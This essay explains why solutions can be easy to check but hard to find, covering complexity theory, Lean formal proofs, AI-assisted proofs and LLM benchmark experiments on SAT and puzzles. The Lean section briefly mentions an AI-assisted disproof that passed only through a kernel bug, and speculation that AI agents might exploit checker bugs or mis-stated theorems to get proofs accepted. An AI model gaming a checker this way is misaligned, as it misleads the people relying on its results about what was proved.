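# Whether AI systems can find solutions that exist but are hard to find

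## What it means for a solution to exist, to be checkable and to be findable

In a search problem, one is given an input and must produce an object that meets a stated condition. Examples include factoring a large number, filling in a sudoku grid and proving a theorem. In many such problems, anyone competent would recognise a correct answer at once, but nobody knows how to find one. Computer scientists have studied this gap for over fifty years. It has recently become a practical question about artificial intelligence, because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) now make serious attempts at problems that people had failed to solve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of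 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, and credited the crucial steps to the company's model Claude.

Formally, a search problem is a relation, meaning a set of pairs (x, y) where y is an acceptable output for the input x. In factoring, x is a whole number and y is any whole number strictly between 1 and x that divides x. A solver needs to return only one acceptable output, even if the input has several. If there are none, as when x is prime, the solver should report that. Theorem proving fits the same definition, with a statement as x and a proof of it as y.

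A solution exists for x if the relation contains a pair that begins with x, whether or not anyone knows it. A solution is checkable if there is a checker, meaning a procedure, model, person or experiment that takes x and a proposed y and determines whether y is correct. A solution is findable if someone who has only x can produce a correct y with the resources they can spare. A claim that a solution is findable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is searching and with what resources.

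Checking a solution can also take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99%" sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole proof, which took from January 2003 to August 2014.

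### Factoring 8,051

The number 8,051 has the factors 83 and 97. Anyone given both factors can check them with one multiplication, but someone given only 8,051 has to search for them.

The crudest way to find a factor of 8,051 is to divide it by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and stop when a division leaves no remainder. That takes 82 divisions. The same method works for every search problem whose candidates one can list. It consists of running the checker on each candidate in order and stopping at the first one it accepts. This is called exhaustive search, and it turns any checker for such a problem into a finder. If a solution exists, exhaustive search eventually reaches it, but that can take a very long time.

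Knowing something about the problem shortens the wait. A number that 4 divides is also a number that 2 divides, so one can skip every candidate that is not prime, and 23 divisions (2, 3, 5 and so on up to 83) are enough. Pierre de Fermat's method, from the seventeenth century, uses a different fact: a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), so anyone who can write a number as a difference of two squares has factored it. Start with the smallest whole number whose square exceeds 8,051, which is 90, and subtract:

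90² − 8,051 = 8,100 − 8,051 = 49 = 7²

The factors are therefore 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, and the search took one step.

How long a search takes depends on whether the method exploits a structure that the particular number has. Fermat's method factors 8,051 quickly because the factors, 83 and 97, are close together, on either side of 90. It is much slower than trial division on 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683. Trial division by primes finds the 3 on its second try, while Fermat's method has to test 1,254 values of a, from 90 to 1,343, to find a square.

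This matters little for small numbers. But if a number has 600 digits and its two prime factors have 300 digits each, trial division must try more than 10²⁹⁶ primes, while checking the answer still takes one multiplication. Better methods extend Fermat's idea. The quadratic sieve, for example, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number, which is much easier to find than a difference equal to the number itself. The P versus NP question in complexity theory is, roughly, whether solutions that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly.

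### Ways for a solution to exist

"A solution exists" can describe quite different states of human knowledge, and a success by an AI system means something different in each.

Sometimes a person already has the answer and is withholding it. This is normally the case with a benchmark, a fixed list of test problems that developers use to compare their systems. A solution certainly exists, and someone has already found it, probably with known techniques. The persistent worry is that the answer has leaked into a model's training text, so that the model recalls it instead of finding it.

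A problem that people call open may already have a published answer that they have missed, perhaps because the article is old or uses another field's vocabulary. Finding that article is useful and may be difficult, but an outside observer may not be able to tell whether the system found an existing answer or worked out a proof itself.

A theorem can also guarantee that a solution exists without showing what it is. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^(N−1) by an odd prime N leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves remainder 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime and must have factors other than 1 and itself, but the remainder gives no hint of what they are. This calculation is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, so one can be certain that such a number has factors without knowing how to find them.

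Finally, we may not know whether a solution exists. The American Institute of Mathematics hosts a list of open problems that states each conjecture in formal language, with the word "sorry" as a placeholder for the missing proof. Nobody knows which of these conjectures can be proved. A conjecture may be false, in which case it has no proof (unless mathematics is inconsistent), or the usual axioms may not settle it. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, and until 20 November 2026 nobody was justified in saying that a proof of it existed.

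Exhaustive search helps least in this last case. One can list all possible proofs by length and check each one. The search will stop if a proof exists and run forever if none does, but while it is still running, one can't tell from it which is the case. The essay *The Mathematician at the Wall* says, "Checking is decidable, theoremhood is undecidable." This means that no general procedure can take any statement of ordinary mathematics and determine whether it has a proof. Some restricted theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, do have such a procedure, but number theory does not. So when a system fails to prove an open conjecture, there may be no proof to find.

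### What Lean checks

Proofs in prose leave many steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof is written in a programming language with exact rules, and a program checks every step. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives the size of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, as the main reason for choosing the language.

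The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* has an example short enough to read in full. With the names changed, it runs:

```
theorem swap (r s : Prop) : r ∧ s → s ∧ r :=
  fun ⟨hr, hs⟩ => ⟨hs, hr⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions r and s, if "r and s" holds, then "s and r" holds. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "r and s" is a pair: a proof of r (here hr) and a proof of s (here hs). A proof of the whole theorem is then a function that takes such a pair and swaps its members. If the right side were ⟨hr, hs⟩, Lean would reject the line because it would have a proof of r where the statement requires a proof of s.

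Real proofs rely heavily on abbreviations and automation. One large part of Lean expands all of that into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks the expanded version step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business or how anyone arrived at the figures. Formal proof matters so much for judging AI systems because nobody has to trust the model or even follow its argument. Checking a proof also takes far less work than finding one. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independently written checker processed all of it in under 28 minutes.

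When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement should follow from Lean's axioms. A sound checker never accepts a wrong solution, but Lean's kernel has not always met that standard. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture (the claim that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1), and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

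Some people wondered whether AI agents might start hunting for such bugs to avoid the work of proving things. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has yet to see an agent do this unless someone asked it to. But AI models had made bugs much easier to find, and he built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it is reliable. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and con-leche still runs on a compiler that could have faults, so de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, recommends running it alongside a translation into another programming language. Some doubt remains, but it is small, and other concerns are more pressing for a proof that several current checkers accept.

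The bigger worry is whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean's reference manual treats this as a separate question from whether the proof is valid, and no kernel can check it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

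That slip does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A stray condition that makes the formal theorem easier than the intended one is worse. The checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and a system that searches for whatever the checker accepts may well find one.

The only way to catch a mismatch between a Lean statement and the intended theorem is to read the statement carefully, and statements can be long. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Some mismatches are easy to see. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers by an AI model, 290 of them with Lean code that Buzzard could examine. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that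 it did. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow passed its Lean checks, but mathematicians still argued over whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

It helps a great deal if someone other than the prover writes the formal statement beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) could later use two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

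### How a language model makes several attempts

Lean checks a proof the same way however it was found. Finding one by exhaustive search would take far too long, even for a theorem that a first-year student would find too obvious to prove. The second line of the example above is 24 characters long. With 100 different characters to choose from, there are 10⁴⁸ possible lines of that length. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 10³⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

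A language model instead writes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Two attempts at the same question will therefore usually differ somewhere, and an early difference, such as arguing by contradiction rather than by induction, can change everything that follows. A setting called temperature controls how often the program departs from the most likely token, and at temperature zero the attempts are nearly identical. Users can also get variety by rewording the question, or by showing the model the checker's error messages and letting it try again, though attempts made with this feedback are not independent of the earlier ones.

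So a model is a way of searching that strongly favors some candidates from the start. Blind listing treats all 10⁴⁸ lines alike, while a model trained on plenty of Lean puts most of its probability on a handful of them. If it writes a correct line in half its attempts, it has cut the search by nearly 48 orders of magnitude. It is much harder to say how far that concentration extends beyond problems resembling the training text, and most disputes about what AI systems can find are about this question.

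The solve rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by a given system at a given problem succeeds. (Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.) A small p is tolerable if there is a sound checker that takes few resources to run. At p = 1/1,000, the system needs 1,000 independent attempts on average to produce a correct answer, and the checker rejects the failures. Without a checker, the system still produces about one correct answer per 1,000 attempts, but nobody can tell which one it is.

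### Solving once and solving reliably

An open problem only needs to be solved once. A proof is just as valid if the system had only a small chance of finding it, such as p = 1/1,000,000. Such a success shows that this system, with this budget and whatever help people gave it, could find this solution. It doesn't show how many other problems the same people tried and failed to solve, and announcements seldom mention those.

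To show that a system reliably solves a class of problems, someone has to test it on a list drawn up in advance and count the failures. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports the AI company Mistral's claim that its model solves 587 of the 672 problems (87%) in PutnamBench, a set of Lean problems from a university mathematics competition. On FATE-X, a set of doctoral-level algebra problems, it solves 34%. These are the company's own numbers, and any such score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem, since a single success in a thousand tries can count as "solved". Even so, they support a guess about how the model would do on a similar competition problem, which a proof of one famous theorem would not.

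A handful of failed attempts is weak evidence that a solution is out of reach, because a system with p = 0.1 on some problem will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Success or failure on one instance is also a poor guide to nearby instances. Someone who had seen Fermat's method only on 8,051 would badly misjudge how it does on 8,049.

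## What complexity theory proves about finding checkable solutions

Complexity theory studies how the time a method needs grows with the length of its input. Trial division may need about 10^(d/2) divisions to factor a number of d digits, so adding two digits makes it take ten times as long. Checking the factors by long multiplication takes about d² steps, so doubling the number of digits makes the check take four times as long. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as d².

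The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" answer has evidence that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines NP using a relation R(x, y) like the one that defines a search problem. The answer for x is "yes" exactly when some y satisfies R(x, y), where the length of y is at most polynomial in the length of x and a polynomial-time method can test R. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

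"Polynomial" is a rough stand-in for "fast". Cook points out that a method that takes n^100 steps is useless even for n = 10, and Aaronson (2017) grants in *P ?= NP* that 1.0000001^n steps would be better than n^1000 at any practical size. But such cases are rare, and most problems in P that people care about can be solved in n, n² or n³ steps.

The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes the formula true. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the formula. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Leonid Levin reached a similar result independently in the Soviet Union. The proof turns the checker for any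 problem in NP into a formula. The formula describes every step of the checker's computation, with variables standing for the unknown solution, so it is satisfiable exactly if there is a solution the checker would accept.

Researchers have since shown that many hundreds of other problems are NP-complete, including many in scheduling and routing. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, but most researchers believe it, partly because programmers with strong commercial reasons to find a fast method for any of these problems have failed for decades.

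### From yes-or-no answers to a solution

P and NP are about whether a solution exists, while a search problem asks for the solution itself. For SAT the difference hardly matters. Take this formula, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c)

Suppose we had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly tells us whether any given formula is satisfiable, but never gives the values. We can still get the values out of it:

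1. We submit the whole formula. The answer is yes, so there is something to find.
2. We set a to true and submit what remains. The second part now requires c to be true and the third requires c to be false, so the answer is no. Therefore a must be false.
3. We keep a false, set b to true and submit again. Only the last part still imposes anything, namely that c is true. The answer is yes, so we keep b true.
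4. We set c to true. The answer is yes, and we have a solution: a false, b true, c true.

With n variables this takes n + 1 questions, whereas exhaustive search may have to try 2^n assignments. For 100 variables, that is 101 questions against about 10³⁰ assignments. The same method works for every NP-complete problem, so a fast way of telling whether solutions exist would also give a fast way of finding them. If P = NP, then solutions can be found quickly for every search problem whose solutions are reasonably short and quick to check.

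For factoring, a useful yes-or-no question is "Does 8,051 have a divisor greater than 1 and less than d?" Halving the range of possible values with each answer leads to the factor 83 in about 13 questions. No polynomial-time method is known for answering such questions. Asking "Is 8,051 composite?" doesn't help, because Fermat's little theorem settles it without giving a factor.

### Levin's universal search

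Levin also found a single method that is, in one sense, the best possible for every search problem with a fast checker. It runs all possible programs at once on the input x, checks each output, and stops when the checker accepts one.

There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get an equal share of the time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple version in which the first program on a list gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on. Levin's version gives each program of length l bits about 2^(−l) of the time. If some program of length l would find and check a solution in t steps, the universal search finds one in at most about 2^l × t steps.

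Nobody needs to know which program that is or to have proved that it works. Most of the programs output nonsense, which the checker rejects. This is one precise sense in which being able to check answers helps with finding them. But the checker runs on every proposed answer, so, as Hutter notes, the method is effective only when checking is fast.

The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the length of the input. No method beats Levin's search by more than a constant factor, and complexity theorists usually ignore such factors. Aaronson points out the odd consequence that if P = NP, we already have a method that finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, because some program does so and Levin's search runs it.

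The constant makes Levin's search impractical. A program of 100 bytes is 800 bits long, so it gets one step in every 2^800, which is more than 10^240. If that program could factor a number in a millisecond, Levin's search might need 10^237 seconds. Hutter found a variant that is only about five times slower than the best program that provably solves the problem, plus a fixed delay. But that delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the program is correct, and he calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

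Levin argues in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove hard theorems, so they must contain some fairly efficient and general method of guessing. Under his scheme, each unnecessary bit in a program doubles its running time, so the programming language needs to express useful ideas without waste. Whether the constant factors in the running time have to be large is an open question. Levin asks whether every method for an NP-complete search problem can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs.

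A language model also divides its attempts unevenly among the candidates, but training determines the shares, whereas in Levin's scheme they depend only on length. Levin's theorem doesn't establish how large a share training gives to correct answers.

### When a solution is certain to exist

TFNP is the class of search problems in which every input has a short solution and a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a proposed solution is correct. Factoring is in TFNP because every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factorisation.

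In the pigeonhole problem, n pigeons go into n − 1 holes, so at least two must share a hole, and the task is to find two that do. This is easy given a list of each pigeon's hole. It gets hard when the input is instead a short program that computes each pigeon's hole, because the number of pigeons can then be exponentially larger than the input. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) explains this for a version with twice as many pigeons as holes.

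Suppose a program turns every 300-digit number into a number of at most 299 digits. There are nine times as many inputs as outputs, so an enormous number of pairs of inputs must share an output, and running the program twice checks a proposed pair. But if the program scrambles its inputs well, trying inputs at random takes roughly 10^150 runs to find such a pair.

The other famous example is finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategy for each player in a game, possibly a random mixture of moves, such that nobody would do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium. With two players, one can check a proposed equilibrium quickly by computing how well each move would do against the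 opponent's mixture. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium in general.

*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Paul Goldberg, 2011) explains why finding an equilibrium almost certainly can't be shown to be as hard as SAT. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any formula into a game, and turn any equilibrium of that game back into a correct answer about whether the formula is satisfiable. Every game has an equilibrium, including the games that come from unsatisfiable formulas. For such a formula, the equilibrium would be short, easily checked evidence that no assignment works. Most researchers believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no such evidence, a conjecture written NP ≠ coNP.

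Christos Papadimitriou sorted the problems in TFNP by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution. One of his classes, PPAD, involves finite networks of one-way arrows in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. If a point has an arrow out and none in, it begins a path, and that path must end somewhere. The task is to find any point, other than the given start, where a path begins or ends. Following the arrows from the start always finds one, but it can take exponentially many steps because a short program can describe a network with exponentially many points.

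Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain how Nash's theorem reduces to a path argument of this type through a theorem about fixed points. In the 2000s several researchers proved the converse, that one can quickly turn any problem in PPAD into the problem of finding an equilibrium, even with only two players. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete. So a proof that solutions exist, even one that describes a route to them, may not help us find one in a reasonable time.

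### Hard on typical inputs

A problem is worst-case hard if every fast method fails on some inputs. Those inputs may be too contrived to come up in practice. Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time method that works on "most" inputs, which would bring most of the practical benefits of P = NP.

Average-case hardness is the stronger property that every fast method fails on typical inputs from a stated distribution. The choice of distribution matters a great deal. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding some factor of a random number is usually trivial. Multiply two random 300-digit primes, however, and no known method will recover them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. (Researchers who test language models on random SAT formulas choose their distribution with the same care.)

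Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, every fast method has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. Someone can therefore create a hard problem they already know the answer to by choosing a random x, publishing f(x) and asking for an input that produces it.

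In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything that had been proved. He explained them with a story about a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with problems he can't solve.

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something practically as good | Nothing: if Grouse can check an answer, Gauss can find one |
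| Heuristica | Some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Look for a hard problem, which takes him about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Some problems in NP are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Pose problems that Gauss can't solve, without being able to solve them himself |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Pose problems that Gauss can't solve, then show him the solution |
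| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Share a secret with another pupil by talking openly in front of Gauss |

Pessiland is the bleakest world because typical problems are too hard to solve and their hardness doesn't provide useful cryptography. Cryptographers generally assume that we live in Cryptomania. If we lived in Heuristica instead, P ≠ NP would be true but would rarely prevent people from finding a checkable solution.

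### Common solutions that are hard to recognise

So far, solutions have been easy to check and hard to find, but the reverse can also be true. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. Ramsey theory studies how large a graph must be before it has to contain a group of k vertices that are either all joined to one another or all unjoined. For example, any six people must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A good Ramsey graph has many vertices but contains no such group of k vertices.

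In 1947 Paul Erdős proved that such graphs exist without exhibiting one. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of 1,024 vertices to decide whether to join it. Any particular group of 20 vertices contains 190 pairs, so the chance that they are all joined or all unjoined is 2 × 2^(−190), or 2^(−189). There are fewer than 2^139 groups of 20, so the probability that the graph contains any uniform group of 20 is less than 2^139 × 2^(−189) = 2^(−50), which is less than one in 10^15.

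So nearly every graph on 1,024 vertices is good, and tossing a coin for each possible edge will almost always produce one. Proving that a particular graph is good is much harder, because there are more than 10^41 groups of 20 vertices to rule out. Clever methods can handle 1,024 vertices by skipping nearly all of these groups. But as graphs grow, with k set to twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of vertices, every known method needs more than polynomial time. Mathematicians have also looked for an explicit construction, a fast procedure that uses no coin tosses and provably gives a good graph every time. Over decades they have come closer to Erdős's bound but have not matched it.

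### Is checking easier than finding in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the common belief that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people get this idea from thinking about NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would show only that *among problems where checking is easy*, checking can be easier than finding, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

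His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts. If a program H could always do this, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and can't exist.

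Several readers replied that the two tasks in this example differ in kind. Someone writing a halting program needs to produce only one, and can choose which, while the checker has to handle *all* programs, including ones designed to defeat it. One commenter suggested splitting the dispute into two claims, both probably true: doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy.

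Another reader argued that anyone who submits a program should also have to submit a proof that it halts, and that the checker may reject the program if the proof is too hard to follow. This rule, which Lean also uses, makes checking easy again. Someone who delegates work can likewise send back any program that does not obviously halt.

This reply works only when suitable evidence exists. Another example in the comments is a semiprime, which is a product of two primes. Semiprimes are easy to make and hard to recognise, but whoever makes one can provide the two primes as evidence. Someone who makes a Ramsey graph by tossing half a million coins has no comparable evidence to provide.

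Claims that are hard to check are usually claims about every case. One successful attack proves that a piece of code has a security hole, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. Similarly, a single assignment shows that a logical formula is satisfiable, but showing that it is true under every assignment requires an argument that covers them all. According to Cook, the conjecture NP ≠ coNP is equivalent to the claim that no formal proof system has polynomial-length proofs of every formula that is true under all assignments. Wentworth is therefore right that easy checking is a special property that many tasks lack. But his argument gives no reason to doubt that a checker is useful for a task that has it, such as proving a theorem in Lean.

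### Searching for proofs

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, written before anyone had defined P or NP, Kurt Gödel considered a machine that determines whether a statement has a proof of length n. He asked how quickly its running time must grow with n. If the time grew only like n or n², he wrote, this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude". Mathematicians could choose a very large n and leave yes-or-no questions to the machine, and if it found no proof, they would have no reason to think further about the problem.

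In modern terms, the problem is to decide whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. The input consists of the statement and n, with n written as a row of n marks so that the input is at least as long as the proof. The problem is in NP because a checker can verify a proof of that length quickly.

Finding proofs of bounded length is also NP-complete, because one can translate SAT into it. A given formula becomes the statement that some assignment makes the formula true. If such an assignment exists, writing it down and working through the formula gives a short proof. If none exists, the statement is false, so sound axioms do not prove it. A fast method for finding bounded proofs would therefore solve SAT and every other problem in NP.

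Without the length limit, no program can compute, for every statement, a length at which the search for a proof can stop. Suppose a program B could read any statement and compute a number at least as large as the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. An exhaustive search up to that length would then settle whether the statement has a proof. If a program M halts, writing out its run step by step proves the statement "program M halts". If M doesn't halt, the statement is false and has no proof. B would therefore let us determine whether any program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

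No computable function of a theorem's length, however fast it grows, bounds the length of its shortest proof. For 2^n, 2^(2^n), or any other function a computer could calculate, there are theorems n symbols long whose shortest proofs are longer than the function's value. Gödel's machine could show that a conjecture has no proof of up to a billion symbols, but in general this would not rule out a proof of two billion.

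Length is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to find, since, as Levin points out, a shorter proof may be harder to find than a longer one. For each program that produces the proof, he adds the program's length to the logarithm of its running time, and he takes the smallest total as the measure of difficulty. A long proof that follows a simple plan has a low total. This measure also applies to a single theorem, whereas P and NP concern infinite families of problems. For any one theorem, there is always a fast program that finds a proof, because a program can have the proof written into it and print it.

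Aaronson's 2017 survey gives an example of a search so hopeless that nobody attempts it: using brute force to look for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with up to a billion lines. Alpöge's Lean proof is far shorter, so a proof within that limit did exist. Finding it shows that this one instance had a structure somebody could exploit, but brings us no closer to resolving P versus NP.

### What is proved and what is assumed

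Turing's theorem and the absence of a computable bound on proof length are unconditional, at least for axioms that prove no false statements about which programs halt. Levin's guarantee, Nash's theorem and Erdős's counting argument are also unconditional. The NP-completeness and PPAD-completeness results are proved too, but they show only that if one problem is hard, so is another.

For a few solvable problems, researchers have proved outright that every method is slow. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved this for the problem of telling true statements from false ones in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Every procedure for doing so needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c > 0. According to Aaronson, perfect play in chess on an n × n board also provably takes exponential time if games may last long enough. But these problems lie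 outside NP or are not known to be in it, so the results don't show that easily checked solutions can be hard to find.

Every claim in complexity theory that easily checked solutions are hard to find rests on an unproved assumption. If P = NP, factoring and finding Nash equilibria are easy, no function is one-way, and there is a fast way to certify Ramsey graphs. The assumptions differ in strength. If one-way functions exist, some problems in NP are hard on average, and if some are hard on average, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either converse, so even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether typical problems are hard.

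## Experiments on puzzles of controlled difficulty

Researchers can use puzzles to test how well a particular language model searches, which they can't learn from theorems about whole classes of problems. A researcher writes a program that generates puzzles of any chosen size, uses ordinary software to count the solutions to each one, and then measures a model's accuracy as the puzzles get harder. Newly generated puzzles are unlikely to be in the training text, and the researcher knows whether a solution exists.

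### Random 3-SAT

The standard choice is 3-SAT, an NP-complete form of satisfiability in which each clause of the formula joins three variables or their negations with "or". To generate a random formula, researchers fix the number of variables n and the number of clauses m, then draw the clauses at random.

A clause such as (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) fails only when a is false, b is true and c is false, so it rules out one assignment in eight. A random formula with n variables and m such clauses therefore has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. For 75 variables and 320 clauses, that is about 10,000 solutions among about 4 × 10²² assignments. Roughly half of these formulas have no solution, so the rest average about 20,000 each.

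The ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard a random formula is. When the ratio is low, there are so many solutions that almost any sensible series of choices leads to one. When it is high, contradictions appear after the first few choices, so a program can quickly show that no solution exists. In between, at about 4.27, large formulas switch abruptly from almost always to almost never satisfiable. Near that point, a wrong early choice may not cause a contradiction until much later, and the running time of SAT solvers (programs built for this problem) rises steeply.

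Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They presented many of the formulas as menu problems, in which each person likes some dishes and dislikes others, and the model must choose what to order so that everyone has at least one preference met. OpenAI's GPT-4 did fairly well at low and high ratios, but its accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. It also did better on formulas with more solutions. The team concluded that GPT-4 was relying on statistical cues, such as treating a very long formula as unsatisfiable, and thought that larger models were unlikely to do radically better in the hard region.

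That forecast did not hold up. When Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, most models still scored about 10% in the hard region. But DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering, scored higher there than the other models did on easy formulas. Its accuracy hardly depended on how many solutions a formula had, and its written reasoning resembled a tree search that backs up after a contradiction. Size can't explain the difference, because R1 has the same base model as DeepSeek V3, which did poorly.

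These formulas had at most ten variables, so a computer can try every assignment (at most 1,024) in an instant. The experiments therefore measure how well a model carries out a small search in writing, and they are much too small to test whether a model can get around NP-completeness.

### Larger formulas

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve models on problems with up to 140 variables and found a flaw in the usual scoring method. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time. A model that always gives this answer gets a perfect score at low ratios of clauses to variables without solving anything.

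They therefore built pairs of formulas by taking an unsatisfiable formula and changing or deleting a single piece until it became satisfiable. A model gets credit only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" now scores 0%, and guessing at random scores 25% on average.

On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables. At 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of the runs finished in time, so that figure is unreliable. Models without long reasoning typically scored below 20% at 25 or more variables. GPT-5 still did well on 50-variable formulas in 2-SAT, the version with two variables per clause, for which fast methods exist.

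Other logic tests show that the difficulty at which models start to fail is rising quickly. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5's score fell below 40% on the longest of 200 problems. Its successor GPT-5.2 declined only mildly, and Google's Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles:

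- In the Tower of Hanoi, one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, two colours of checkers in a row must change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, one rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

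Adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks makes each puzzle harder. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, after which the reasoning models wrote less even though the task had become longer. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not prevent the collapse. The Apple team saw this as a fundamental limit of such models.

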